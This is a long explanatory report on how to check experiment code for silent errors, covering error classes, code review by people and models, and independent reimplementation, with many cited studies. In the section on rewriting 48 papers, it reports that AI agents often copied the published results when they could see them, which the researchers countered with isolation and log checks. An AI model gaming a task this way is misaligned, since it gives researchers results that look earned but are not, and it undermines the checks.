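# Checking experiment code without reading every line: reimplementation, differential testing, known-answer data, ablations and seeds

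## What is being checked, and what kinds of error hide in experiment code?

Experiment code is all the code that turns raw data into a reported number, which then goes into a paper or a decision. It is usually a pipeline, a chain of programs that each work on the previous one's output. People notice and repair a program that crashes, but a silent error changes the reported number without causing a crash or a warning, and everything else looks normal.

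Traditionally, a person, or lately a model, checks experiment code by reading it line by line and judging it without relying on new runs. The alternatives all involve running something. A second team can rewrite the pipeline from its specification (the written statement of what the code should compute) and compare results. A researcher can feed the pipeline data with a known answer, remove a component to see what changes, or repeat the run with different random numbers. Each of these checks finds some errors and misses others, so this section starts with the errors.

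### From raw data to a number

In an invented experiment, a researcher wants to know whether a language model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a sentence, contain information about whether the sentence is true. The researcher runs true and false statements through the model and saves the activations from one middle layer. The researcher then fits a linear probe, a simple classifier that labels a statement true if a weighted sum of its activations passes a threshold. As a baseline, the researcher asks the same model whether each statement is true. The probe scores 91% and the baseline 84%, and the researcher concludes that the activations hold information about truth that is missing from the model's answers.

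The first stage of this pipeline is loading, where the code reads a file of statements and labels. Almost any file of the right shape will load. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), AI reviewers of time-series analyses found that code had loaded data in reverse chronological order and that observations had dropped out unnoticed. Human reviewers had not raised these points.

The researcher then prepares the data by cleaning it, rescaling it, and splitting the statements into a training set, from which the probe learns, and a test set, on which the researcher scores it. Code with a wrong constant can still run without an error. For example, the same AI reviewers found analyses of stock-market data that assumed 365 observations a year, when markets trade on about 252 days.

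Training tolerates faults more than any other stage, because the program can still reduce the error by making small adjustments to whichever weights are available. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) lists faults such as a layer that is defined but never used, or an optimizer (the routine that adjusts the weights) that holds only some of the weights. A model with such a fault still trains but ends up worse than it should be, and nobody notices the difference because nobody knows how well it should have performed.

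Evaluation turns predictions into a score, and a mistake here can make a bad model look perfect. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes an AI agent in a prediction contest whose code stored the true outcomes as text but gave the scoring function the integers 0, 1 and 2 as the possible labels. The function returned a log-loss of 0.0, the best possible value, whatever the predictions were. An automatic search for the best solution then ranked this one first.

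Errors can also enter at the last stage, reporting. The reviewers in *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* found results typed into a report that did not match the output of the accompanying code.

### The oracle problem

In software testing, an oracle is any source of the correct output for a given input. A payroll program has one, because an accountant can work out a payslip by hand. The probe experiment has no oracle, since a researcher who already knew that the correct accuracy was 86% would have little reason to run it.

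This is the oracle problem, which is much older than machine learning. Kanewala and Bieman (2018), in *Testing Scientific Software*, reviewed 62 studies and put it among the main obstacles to testing scientific software. Without an oracle, the output of a program may not show whether the theory or the code is wrong. Kanewala and Bieman cite scientists who thought they had to modify their physics model or develop new algorithms, but later traced the trouble to small faults in the code.

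Researchers fall back on whether a result looks plausible. A probe that scored 30% on a two-way question would make anyone look for a bug, but 91% looks fine, and so would 86% or 94%. Researchers are also more likely to look for bugs when a result disappoints them, so an error that produces the result they hoped for tends to go into the paper.

### Six classes of error

Suppose the probe experiment contains six planted errors, A to F, one from each of six classes.

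The simplest kind of error is an implementation slip, where the author knew what the program should compute but wrote something else. The log-loss of 0.0 came from such a slip. In the probe experiment, error A is an off-by-one mistake that makes the code save activations from one layer below the intended one. The probe trains on that layer too, and its score does not show which layer was used.

Some programs accept a setting but never use it. *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a published speech-synthesis repository that accepts a random-state argument but never passes it to a random generator, so two runs with the same seed split the data differently. Error E is of this kind. The configuration file sets the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the probe's weights small so that it does not memorise its training set. The program parses this value but does not use it when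 fitting the probe.

A third class of error is misreading what the data or the specification means. Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, gave Claude Sonnet 5 thirty questions, three times each, about data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. Eurostat labels its data with compact codes. When the model was given only the question, the dataset's name and the required output format, 71 of its 90 programs ran, and 46 of those (64.8%) gave a silently wrong answer, mostly because they selected the wrong slice of the data. A card explaining the codes cut these wrong selections from 39 to 4 and the share of silent errors to 33.3%. Allowing up to three attempts brought that share down to somewhat over a fifth.

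Repetition is of limited use for catching misreadings. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), coding agents that misunderstood a task produced nearly identical wrong patches run after run. Error C in the probe experiment is a misreading. The label column holds T, F and N, where N stands for "not verified", but the author read it as "no" and counted those statements as false.

A design fault is a mistake in what the author intended, which the code then carries out exactly. The best-known case is leakage, where information about the test set reaches training, for example because a programmer computes the average used for rescaling over all the data before splitting it. Samsonau cites a count by Kapoor and Narayanan of 329 papers affected by leakage, across 17 fields. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) reports that Luo and colleagues found leakage, misused metrics and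 flattering choices of dataset in two open-source "AI scientist" systems, and needed the logs and code to detect them. Error B is leakage by near-duplicates. "Paris is the capital of France" is in the training set and "The capital of France is Paris" is in the test set, so the probe can score well by memorization. The baseline gets no such help because it learns nothing from the training set.

Errors can also come from libraries or the environment, when the author's code looks right but something it depends on doesn't behave as the author expects. Gwardys found one in GCViT, an image classifier in the widely used timm library. The classifier's output for one image depended on which other images were in the batch, and the loss and accuracy curves showed no sign of the problem. *Ekka* (2026), a study of 70 reported issues in software for running language models, found that the most common symptom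 was text that looked valid while benchmark scores fell.

The environment also includes the scaffolding around an experiment. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), a length limit in the harness cut off long replies. One arm of the experiment produced longer replies than the other, so it lost more of its work and looked worse for that reason alone. Error D in the probe experiment comes from the software that runs the baseline. A chat model's input should have template markers around each turn of a conversation, but this software sends the bare question unless the caller requests the template. Without the template, the model answers less well, which lowers the baseline score.

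The last class of error involves no faulty code. The seed, the number that starts the random generator, determines things like how the data is split and the order of training, so a correct program gives somewhat different scores for different seeds. In error F, much of the seven-point gap between probe and baseline comes from one lucky seed, and the researcher mistakes this chance result for a real one.

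| Error | What happens in the invented experiment | Class | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Activations come from one layer too low | Slip in implementation | Moves the 91% by an unknown amount |
| B | Near-duplicates sit in both training and test sets | Fault of design | Raises the 91% |
| C | The code for "unverified" counts as "false" | Misreading | Changes what both scores measure |
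| D | Baseline text lacks the chat template | Library or environment | Lowers the 84% |
| E | The program parses the regularisation setting and ignores it | Setting never applied | The 91% belongs to a different probe from the one described |
| F | One lucky seed supplies much of the gap | Chance result | Widens the gap |

The boundaries between the classes are slightly blurred. One could fairly call D a slip if the manual for the baseline's software tells callers to request the template. The classes are still worth separating because they relate differently to the specification. Errors A and E contradict it, so carefully comparing the code with the specification could expose them. Error B may well be in the specification already, in which case code that follows the specification faithfully will reproduce the error.

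### How to measure a check

Measuring how good a check is requires pipelines with known faults. The usual method is to inject a bug into working code and see whether the check flags it. Recall is the share of faulty items that the check flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that it flags.

Recall means little without a false positive rate, because a reviewer that objected to every sentence would catch nearly all of the errors and still be useless. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran AI reviewers over them. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but Litvak did not measure false positives.

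Gwardys measured both detections and false alarms for a tool that runs quick sanity checks on a model before training. The test used 191 models from architecture families not used in developing the tool, with 17 kinds of injected bug. Gwardys counted a detection only if the tool failed the buggy model and passed the same model without the bug. The tool caught 78% of the bugs and failed 11 of the 191 healthy models (6%). An older set of checks failed 64% of the buggy models, but also 24% of the healthy ones. When Gwardys excluded alarms unrelated to the injected bug, the older checks' recall fell to 40%.

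How far to trust an alarm also depends on how common faults are. Imagine 1,000 pipelines and a check with a recall of 78% and a false-alarm rate of 6%. If 100 of the pipelines are faulty, the check raises 78 true alarms and 54 false ones, so about four alarms in ten are mistaken. If 500 are faulty, it raises 390 true alarms and 30 false ones, so about one in fourteen is mistaken.

Some injected bugs turn out to be harmless. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent plant bugs in 222 working machine-learning repositories, and needed a separate step to establish which edits lowered the score. More seriously, injected bugs may not resemble the bugs that people and agents make. Gwardys looked at 28 reproduced bugs from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and found that the tool could detect only three. The 78% therefore applies to the 17 kinds of bug that Gwardys chose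 to inject, and is weak evidence about experiment code in general.

The code that measures results can also contain silent errors. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, used 46 injected faults to compare ways of testing agent-written programs. After the runs, they found that their harness called every test without arguments. Tests that needed arguments had therefore failed on every program, even correct ones, and these made up 282 of the 323 tests they had classified as invalid.

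### More code than anyone reads

All of these errors existed when people wrote every line, but there is now much more code. As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code, according to *When AI builds itself*. In the second quarter of that year, a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this figure overstates the gain in productivity. Many of its staff judge Claude's code to be about as good as human code. Even if they are right, eight times as much code at the same error rate contains eight times as many errors.

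Code review has not kept up with the amount of code being written. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that in open-source AI repositories, the code submitted by the median regular contributor rose by 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026, while human review comments per thousand lines fell by roughly half. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

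He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed one mid-sized software company that had set out to double its output with AI. The number of proposed code changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%.

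However, the company did not reverse a larger share of its changes, and He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That is mildly reassuring for a commercial product, but much less so for experiment code, because people reverse a change only after they notice that something has broken. Customers complain when a product stops working, whereas experiment code has no customers to report that a probe's accuracy should have been 86%.

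## What does reading the code catch, and what does it miss?

Line-by-line review is the usual way to check code, but the reviewer sees only the text of the code. Much of what determines a result is elsewhere, in the data files, inside a library, or in how training changes the weights over thousands of steps.

### What a reader can see

A reader can compare what the code does with what its author wrote about it. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to judge 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from human reviewers, and the rest came from three AI models that could open the authors' code. The scientists named an AI reviewer's inspection of the code as a strength in 28 comments.

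One of these papers described a wireless health-monitoring patch that sampled an accelerometer up to 800 times a second. An AI reviewer read the device's code and found a 500-millisecond pause in the main loop, which allows about two samples a second. The scientist who judged this criticism wrote that, if the code was right, the paper's core data was wrong, and that a human reviewer "would not open up the raw code" to discover it.

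Some leakage is also visible in the code. The code for a paper on predicting which proteins interact chose the best model by its test-set score, and stored that score in a variable called best_valid_f1, as if it came from a separate validation set. Another AI reviewer found that the code predicted links between the test proteins, added them to the network of known links, then used that network to predict the same links again. A scientist read the code, confirmed both faults, and found a similar one in a neighbouring file that the AI reviewer had missed.

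The scientists chose which successes to mention, so these examples do not show how many faults the AI reviewers missed. The reviewers could also run commands, so they could do slightly more than read. Their most common failings were not knowing what a field considers normal (54 comments) and making demands that were too harsh or beyond the paper's scope (46 comments). In another 37 comments, the scientists objected that an AI reviewer had said something was missing when it was in the paper. Kim and colleagues attribute these false claims to models losing track of material spread over many files. This is a particular worry for experiment code because the median paper in the study came with 18 code files, and one came with 8,285.

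Narrower questions are easier to answer reliably, at least for some faults. Samsonau's tool prompts a small model with one prepared question at a time about a file. On hand-labelled notebooks, it found every case of preprocessing leakage, such as rescaling with an average taken over all the data, and 65% of its alarms were right. It found no cases of overlap leakage, where training and test sets share data. On code from published papers, only 5 of the 21 alarms in its most serious category, which includes leakage, were correct.

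### What is not on the page

A reader who does not know what the code should do can only judge whether it looks reasonable. Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, tested this in three small experiments. In each, a model read five Python functions, each with one planted bug, five times without a specification. The first experiment used textbook bugs, such as an off-by-one error in dividing a list into pages, and Claude found all five every time.

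In the second experiment, each function broke a convention of a particular trade, and detection depended on how visible the error was in the code. Claude always caught an insurance calculation that divided by a fixed 365 days, probably because a hard-coded 365 looks suspicious to any programmer. It never caught a function that interpolated interest rates linearly, although bond markets conventionally use log-linear interpolation. In all five readings it raised a concern about sorting instead and declared the code correct. Zietsman had to repeat this experiment because the short descriptions at the top of the functions in the first version stated the conventions, so Claude had been comparing the code with a specification.

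The third experiment used four models from three families. None of them ever caught a function that broke the medical coding rule that a code for an external cause cannot be the principal diagnosis. Another function swapped the fuel reserves for jets and piston aircraft. Gemini caught the swap in all five readings, whereas Claude's responses stated each time that the swapped figures were the official rule. Detection could also depend on a clue as small as an unused import. When Zietsman removed one from a third function, one model's detections fell from five out of five to two.

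Zietsman chose these bugs to test the idea, so the range from 0% to 100% doesn't estimate how often real code contains such faults. But the results show that whether a reader finds a bug can depend on a fact that isn't in the code. The Eurostat codes in Necula's study are a similar case, because a program that selects the wrong one is still perfectly readable.

Papers often leave out details a reader would need to check the code. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) lists the treatment of missing values, sample restrictions and variable transformations as the unstated choices behind many failures to reproduce a result. The code shows which choice the author made, but if nobody wrote down what the author intended, a reader can't check whether the code does it.

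Experiment code also doesn't show what a library does, although a reader can look it up. In the study by Kim and colleagues, one AI reviewer looked up a routine that the authors had called on their matrices in the documentation for SciPy, a widely used library for scientific computing. The documentation warns that the routine returns wrong results without an error if the matrices are not symmetric, which a reader couldn't tell from the line that calls it.

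Even when the code contains everything relevant, the reader may have to work out what values it will produce. *Dude* (2026), a system that looks for mismatches between papers and their code, missed a case where the paper described a module's outputs as unbounded but the code passed them through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A reader can work out the effect of one function, but nobody can tell from reading the code what ten thousand updates will do to a million weights. The best models found 46.7% of the real mismatches between papers and code in the benchmark *SciCoQA* (2026).

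### What human readers find

The strongest evidence for human reading comes from formal inspections, which IBM introduced in the 1970s. Several people prepared separately, went through the code together in a meeting, and followed up on the repairs. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) recounts that inspections of one IBM system found 38 defects per thousand lines, compared with 8 for unit tests, and accounted for 82% of all defects detected in the product. That total excludes any silent errors that nobody found.

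Everyday code review is much lighter and finds less. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues for handing the job to AI agents, cites research in which reviewers' comments were mostly about style, minor improvements and questions of intent. It also cites a study at Microsoft which concluded that code reviews "do not find bugs", meaning deep logic faults, and are mainly useful for spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable.

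Better procedures for reading code do not seem to help much. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) found no significant difference in defects detected, effort or false alarms between readers with and without a checklist. Both groups detected few defects compared with related work. In earlier experiments by Porter and colleagues, reviewers' expertise best predicted how many defects they found, and changes to the process made almost no difference. For experiment code, the relevant expertise includes knowledge of the data and the subject as well as the programming language, and few people have all of it.

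Peer review of papers is an even weaker check on code, because reviewers seldom open it. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) reports that a large effort to reproduce economics and political science papers found coding errors in 25% of them, not counting trivial errors such as a wrong file path.

Giving people an AI assistant has not always helped them find such errors. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, reported that teams without AI found significantly more major errors than teams with an AI assistant, which found 0.4 more per team than teams led by AI. The later journal version, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), also associates AI assistance with finding fewer major errors. The result is weak evidence about reading code with current models, because the teams also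 ran the code and used models from before January 2025.

### What model readers find

Current models rarely miss planted bugs in short programs. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six models from six companies judge whether small Python and Java programs met written requirements. The models accepted about 1% of the buggy programs. They rejected 3.7% of the correct ones when asked only for a verdict, and 5.9% when also asked for an explanation and a fix.

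Farrag repeated an experiment from *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), which found that models often reject correct code, and do so more when they must explain their answers. Part of the original false-alarm rate came from faults in the benchmark. Its verification code defined the tests for one large group of programs but never called them. Farrag found defects in 79 programs that had passed an audit of the labels.

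*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) reports a very different result on problems from two of the same collections. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote two solutions to each of 540 short problems and could see some of the tests. Dong kept the 110 solutions that passed these visible tests but failed a larger hidden set, and sampled 150 that passed both. GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from another company, then read each program eight times, along with the specification and the visible tests. In a single reading, it blocked 10.7% of the defective programs on average. Over eight readings, it blocked 30.0% of them at least once, but also 16.0% of the correct programs.

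The most likely reason for the gap between about 99% and 10.7% is the kind of bug. Dong's defects were a model's own mistakes, and all of them had survived the visible tests, which had already filtered out the easier ones. With eight readings, the same reader blocked 90 of 92 injected bugs but only 33 of the 110 natural defects. The two groups came from different problems, so this is not a clean comparison. Still, a reviewer's recall on planted bugs is likely to overstate their recall on the bugs that remain after testing.

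Dong could raise the recall, but only by accepting more false alarms, as these figures from the study show.

| Programs | How the models read them | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Eight readings | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| General | Twenty readings, shared among three models | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| General | Eight readings, with an instruction to find what the visible tests do not cover | 60.9% | 36.7% |
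| Scientific | Eight readings, task text describes the whole problem | 87.7% | 68.7% |
| Scientific | Eight readings, task text describes the step under review | 72.8% | 36.0% |
| Scientific | One reading, task text describes the step under review | 61.7% | 19.8% |

Twenty readings by three models left 57 of the 110 general defects unflagged. Two model raters agreed that in 44 of these, the specification did not define the correct output for the inputs the program got "wrong". If they are right, the reader had nothing to compare the code with, much like Claude with the interest rates. The evidence is fairly weak, because Dong devised this classification after the fact and one of the raters was the AI agent that had run the study.

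The scientific programs came from SciCode, a benchmark that divides research problems from 16 subfields into steps, with numerical tests written by scientists. Dong used 81 defective solutions and 150 correct ones, and showed the reader no tests. At first, the task text described the whole research problem, although each program was meant to carry out only one step. The reader flagged 87.7% of the defective programs and 68.7% of the correct ones, in some cases objecting that correct code did not solve the whole problem. Dong then rewrote the task text to describe only the single step, without changing the programs. The reader now flagged 72.8% of the defective programs and 36.0% of the correct ones.

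No tests had filtered the easy defects out of this set, so the higher recall does not show that models read scientific code better than general code. Some of the labels may also be wrong, since an independent audit of SciCode found tests that reject correct solutions.

A false-alarm rate of 36.0% is a serious problem. In the earlier example of 1,000 pipelines, of which 100 are faulty, a reader with these rates would raise 73 true alarms and 324 false ones. Somebody would have to investigate about 400 pipelines and would find nothing wrong with about four out of five.

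Dong's own research code also contained a silent error that reviewers missed. In a follow-up study, the code mixed up two data fields, so the models read the wrong program 384 times. The automated checks passed because they only confirmed that every condition of the experiment used the same program, which was true. The model that reviewed the study did not notice the error either. The AI agent running the study found it only when a displayed program returned exactly the answer that the hidden tests supposedly rejected.

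### Does a second, different model help?

If one model overlooks a bug, a model from another company might catch it. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, five in each. Ten were Python code, and the others were tutorials and presentation scripts. One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the errors (56.7%), whereas two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%).

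That could mean that different models catch different errors, or that GPT-5.4 is the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces with complete records, Song's mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors, and two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76. The difference is small enough to be chance, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit comes from using a different model or a stronger one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored no higher than Claude did when reviewing its own work.

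On the ten pieces of code, about 47% of Claude's findings matched a planted error, compared with 36% of GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the planted errors (40%, compared with 37% for Claude). Song did not test these differences for significance, and ten programs are too few to show which model reviews code better.

The scoring may also have exaggerated the mixed pair's advantage. A program matched findings to the planted errors partly by comparing keywords with descriptions in Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English, so Claude may have lost credit for errors it found. A second model is probably still worth having, because the two reviewers' findings overlapped only partly. But the best pair missed 65 of the 150 planted errors.

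### Locating and explaining the fault

A reviewer who reads the code can find the faulty line and explain why it is wrong, while a run by itself can show only that a number is incorrect. If a second team repeats the probe experiment and gets 86% instead of 91%, someone still has to read the code to find out why.

In one example from Farrag, Claude Haiku rejected a function for computing the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It traced the call for 35 and 21 and showed that from the second step the function would keep calling itself with the same arguments. It then moved one term to fix the function, which passed the tests. Across the study, when models correctly rejected a buggy program, 93.1% of their fixes passed the tests. Other models, acting as judges, found that 99.5% of the explanations for these rejections identified the planted defect.

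A reader's explanations are much less dependable for defects that survive testing. Dong kept the full text of the findings from one reading of the 110 defective programs. The reader commented on nine of them and described the actual failure for five to seven, depending on how two raters' verdicts are combined. A reader can therefore block a faulty program for the wrong reason, and its author may then change code that was correct.

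### The six errors in the probe experiment

Error E, the regularisation setting that the program never applies, is the easiest for a reader to find. A text search would show in seconds that the setting's name appears where the program parses the configuration file but not where it fits the probe. Error A is on a single line, but to recognise it the reader needs a specification that names the layer and must know how the library numbers its layers, because some libraries count the model's input vectors as layer 0. Error D is harder because the reader has to notice a missing option. Someone who knows the baseline's software well might notice at once that the chat template is missing, but the call looks normal to anyone else.

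Errors B and C are mostly in the data. The line that splits the statements at random looks right, and only someone who opens the data file will see that both halves contain the fact that Paris is the capital of France. The line that turns every label except T into "false" is also easy to read, and it is wrong only because N means "not verified". A careful reader might ask what N stands for.

For error F, a reader can see that the researcher used a single seed and can object to that, but only rerunning the experiment with another seed will show how much the seven-point gap changes.

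## What does an independent reimplementation find?

In an independent reimplementation, a second person or model writes the pipeline from the specification without seeing the first version's code. If the two versions give different results on the same data, at least one of them is wrong or the specification is ambiguous. The second author can expose a mistake by writing that part correctly, even without noticing the mistake.

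An AI agent can now rewrite a whole pipeline on request, which used to be a lot to ask of a colleague. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) proposes a ladder of trust for agent-written research software, the top of which includes having an agent independently regenerate the analysis.

### The procedure

For the probe experiment, the procedure would go like this.

1. Freeze the specification. The first author writes down everything that determines the result, including the layer, the meaning of each label, the rule for splitting the statements, the strength of regularisation and the exact text that the baseline model receives. Nobody changes this document while the second author is working.
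2. Isolate the second author, who gets the specification and the raw data but neither the first version's code nor its results. Someone who knows that the answer should be 91% will tend to stop looking for bugs on reaching 91%.
3. Write and run the second version. The second author keeps a list of the questions that the specification left open and how they answered each one.
4. Compare the versions at points agreed in advance. Here these could be the number of statements with each label, the text sent to the model, the activations for a few statements, the probe's weights and finally the two scores. The authors also agree how large a difference counts as a disagreement, because two correct runs can differ slightly.
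5. Decide which version is wrong. The earliest point at which the versions differ narrows the search, and someone then compares both versions of that stage with the specification.
6. Repair the faulty code, or the ambiguous sentence in the specification, and compare again. An author who just copies the other version until the numbers match has lost the independent check.

### One training run on two software stacks

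*Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (Tran and Dang, 2026) applies this idea to a complete training pipeline. Tran and Dang fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small released language model, by training it further on 168,574 medical questions and answers. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only a small set of added weights, called an adapter.

Tran and Dang ran the same specification on two software stacks that shared no training code. One used PyTorch, and the other used numbat, a framework they had written from scratch in Zig. A single configuration file fixed the training method, batches, numerical precision and evaluation, and overrode any framework defaults that differed from it.

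They compared the stacks at four levels, ordered so that a failure at one level could explain failures at later ones. First they checked the arithmetic, comparing individual operations and then the untrained model's held-out loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it did not train on. This loss was 3.672389 in both stacks. They then checked loading by comparing every weight after each stack had read the released model from disk. To check data rendering, they compared the exact sequence of tokens (the units of text a model processes) that each stack produced from the same record. Finally, they compared training by measuring held-out loss every 250 updates on the same 512 examples.

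This produced 42 paired measurements, which differed by 0.134% on average and 0.316% at most. Neither stack gave consistently higher measurements. The size of the gradient, which determines how far each update moves the weights, also agreed closely, with medians of 3.238 and 3.240.

Tran and Dang found 17 faults that they had missed while developing with a single implementation. Five caused obvious failures, such as running out of memory. Some of the others slowed training without affecting the losses, so fewer than 12 silently changed a result.

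The worst fault was in the chat template. Qwen3's template begins the reply with an empty reasoning block, but one version of the pipeline used a generic template for the training text. That version's held-out loss was 5.8% higher than the other stack's, even though every training metric looked normal. Fixing the template changed the loss by 0.15, compared with 0.0003 for fixing two faults in the arithmetic and the placement of the adapter.

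That ratio is only a rough guide, because 0.0003 is about a tenth of the average difference that remained between the repaired stacks. But the template's effect was more than 40 times that remaining difference, so it is unlikely to be noise. The fault also shows the advantage of rewriting a whole pipeline over testing a framework. The code for laying out text is specific to each project, so tests of PyTorch or numbat would not have run it.

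Two of the other faults resemble errors from the probe experiment. One program parsed an option for numerical precision and then ignored it, which is another form of error E. Another program evaluated the model without its adapter, so the held-out loss stayed at the untrained value at every checkpoint. Training seemed to have failed, although it was fine.

### Three ways of being independent

Tran and Dang separate three kinds of independence, because two versions can differ in some respects and share everything else.

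Implementations with stack independence use different frameworks, and so different arithmetic code. PyTorch and numbat are independent in this way, so a numerical mistake in one is unlikely to be in the other. Implementations with orchestration independence share a framework but have separately written training loops. Tran and Dang wrote two of these loops for numbat, one in Python and one in Zig. All four implementations, three of which used numbat, finished within 0.15% of one another. Agreement among those three is weak evidence that the arithmetic is correct, because they all ran the same arithmetic code.

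Runtime independence means using programming languages that manage memory and parallel work differently. Tran and Dang ran numbat from six languages. This added nothing to the test of the arithmetic, but it exposed faults in the interface. For example, Go's scheduler could move a calculation from one thread to another partway through. Numbat kept a separate on/off setting for gradient tracking in each thread, so the rest of the calculation ran with a different setting. The program then failed at a different layer on every run.

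They credit this kind of independence with finding four faults and conclude that no other comparison could have found them. That conclusion seems too strong for at least one of the four, the evaluation that ran without the adapter. This fault has no obvious connection to how a language manages memory, and according to their own records, comparing the loss curves also exposed it.

These records are the weakest part of the study. Tran and Dang reconstructed from their development history which check had exposed which fault, and they did not put the faults back one at a time to see which checks would find them. For seven of the 17 faults, including the ignored precision option, they did not credit any of the five kinds of check that the reconstruction covers. They also used only one seed, so they can't tell how 0.134% compares with the difference between two runs of the same stack.

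The faults described in detail seem to have been in numbat or the code around it, and none was clearly in the PyTorch version. This is unsurprising, since numbat was new and PyTorch has had years of use. A researcher who commissions a second version to check the first should expect many of the early disagreements to come from bugs in the second.

### Rewriting 48 papers without their code

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, measured how often AI agents get the same numbers as the original authors. They chose 48 economics and political science papers whose published results other researchers had already reproduced by running the original code. The original programs averaged 5,599 lines, mostly in the statistical languages Stata and R, and the agents wrote their versions in Python.

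A language model first extracted a description of each paper's methods, without any results, and a copy of each results table with the numbers blanked out. The agent received these and the original data, and had to write a program to fill in each table. The agent had to be isolated from the published results because agents in early trials often copied them when they could see them. In the final study, the paper and its code were on the same machine but outside the agent's workspace. Kohler and colleagues searched the logs for forbidden files and web addresses, and had a second model look for signs of cheating and for results typed directly into the programs. They inspected suspicious runs by hand and repeated those with leaks.

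They tested seven combinations of a model and a scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and edit files. Depending on the combination, between 75% and 91% of the agents' regression coefficients had the same sign as the published ones. A regression coefficient estimates how much an outcome changes with some factor, and its sign gives the direction of the change. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time, so 75% is a poor score. These figures exclude the coefficients the agents failed to produce, about a fifth on average.

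For the best combination, GPT-5.4 in a scaffold called OpenCode, more than 80% of coefficients fell within the original 95% confidence interval, compared with just over half for the worst. This is a lenient standard for checking code, because a confidence interval allows for variation between samples of people and the agents analysed the same data. Most correct programs should therefore have matched the published number almost exactly. The strongest agents matched it that closely for somewhat more than 40% of the coefficients they produced.

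Many of the largest discrepancies were harmless differences in units, such as dollars in the paper and cents in the data. For the rest, Kohler and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare the two programs and trace each difference to its source. The most common source was the paper, which had left out or misdescribed something the original code did. The second most common source was a mistake by the agents.

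Two of the papers, for example, did not explain how the data recorded political parties. In one dataset, the code for Democrats was 200. The agent using Claude guessed 100, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode guessed correctly. In the other, A4 and A5 indicated support for the Democrats, but the Claude agent guessed A1 and A2. The better match was therefore partly due to luck or background knowledge, not just programming.

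The ranking of the sources is less certain than these examples. When people checked 53 of the differences, they agreed that 49 were meaningful but confirmed the stated source for only 33 of those. They were unsure about ten and rejected six. On another set of 334 differences, GPT-5.4 attributed 32.6% to the agent, while Claude Opus 4.6 attributed 44.6% to it.

### How much a mismatch means

Kohler and colleagues had two of the agents repeat 20 of the papers, with three attempts each. The letter grades for whole tables were fairly stable, and more than 80% of tables moved by at most one grade. An A meant that a table's numbers were typically within 2% of the originals, and a B within 20%. Individual numbers were much less stable. Between two attempts by the same agent, the same coefficient differed by more than 1.96 of the original standard errors (half the width of a 95% confidence interval)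 in 25% to 32% of cases. In the first version of the study, released in April 2026, they had reported that about half of coefficients differed this much and that the lowest rate of sign agreement was 78%.

An agent whose own runs disagree this often will also disagree with correct code. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 pipelines are faulty. If a rewrite disagrees with all 100 and also with 20% of the 900 correct ones, the researcher will have 280 mismatches to investigate, and the original will be correct in 180 of them. If the published analyses were right, 20% is roughly the best agent's rate of disagreement with correct code.

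The problem was worse with older models. In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) removed functions from working research code and asked agents to rewrite them from the accompanying paper. The functions averaged only 26 lines, and an agent passed if all its results came within 5% of the originals. The best agent passed 36.5% of the time with one function missing and 9.6% with two. A mismatch between an agent's version and the original then usually meant the agent had made a mistake.

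Researchers can learn more from a mismatch by commissioning several rewrites. If three rewrites agree with one another and differ from the original, the original is much more suspect than after a single mismatch, although all three authors could have made the same mistake. If the rewrites disagree with one another, it is more likely that the specification leaves too much open or that the agents are unreliable. The second author's list of open questions helps to distinguish these two explanations, because it shows whether the versions differ where somebody had to guess.

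A more detailed specification should reduce the scatter, but there is little evidence that it does. For ten papers, Kohler and colleagues replaced the structured description of the methods with looser prose, like that in a well-written methods section. The papers' grades fell by about a third of a step, which was within the variation between repeated runs.

### Knowing that something is wrong without knowing where

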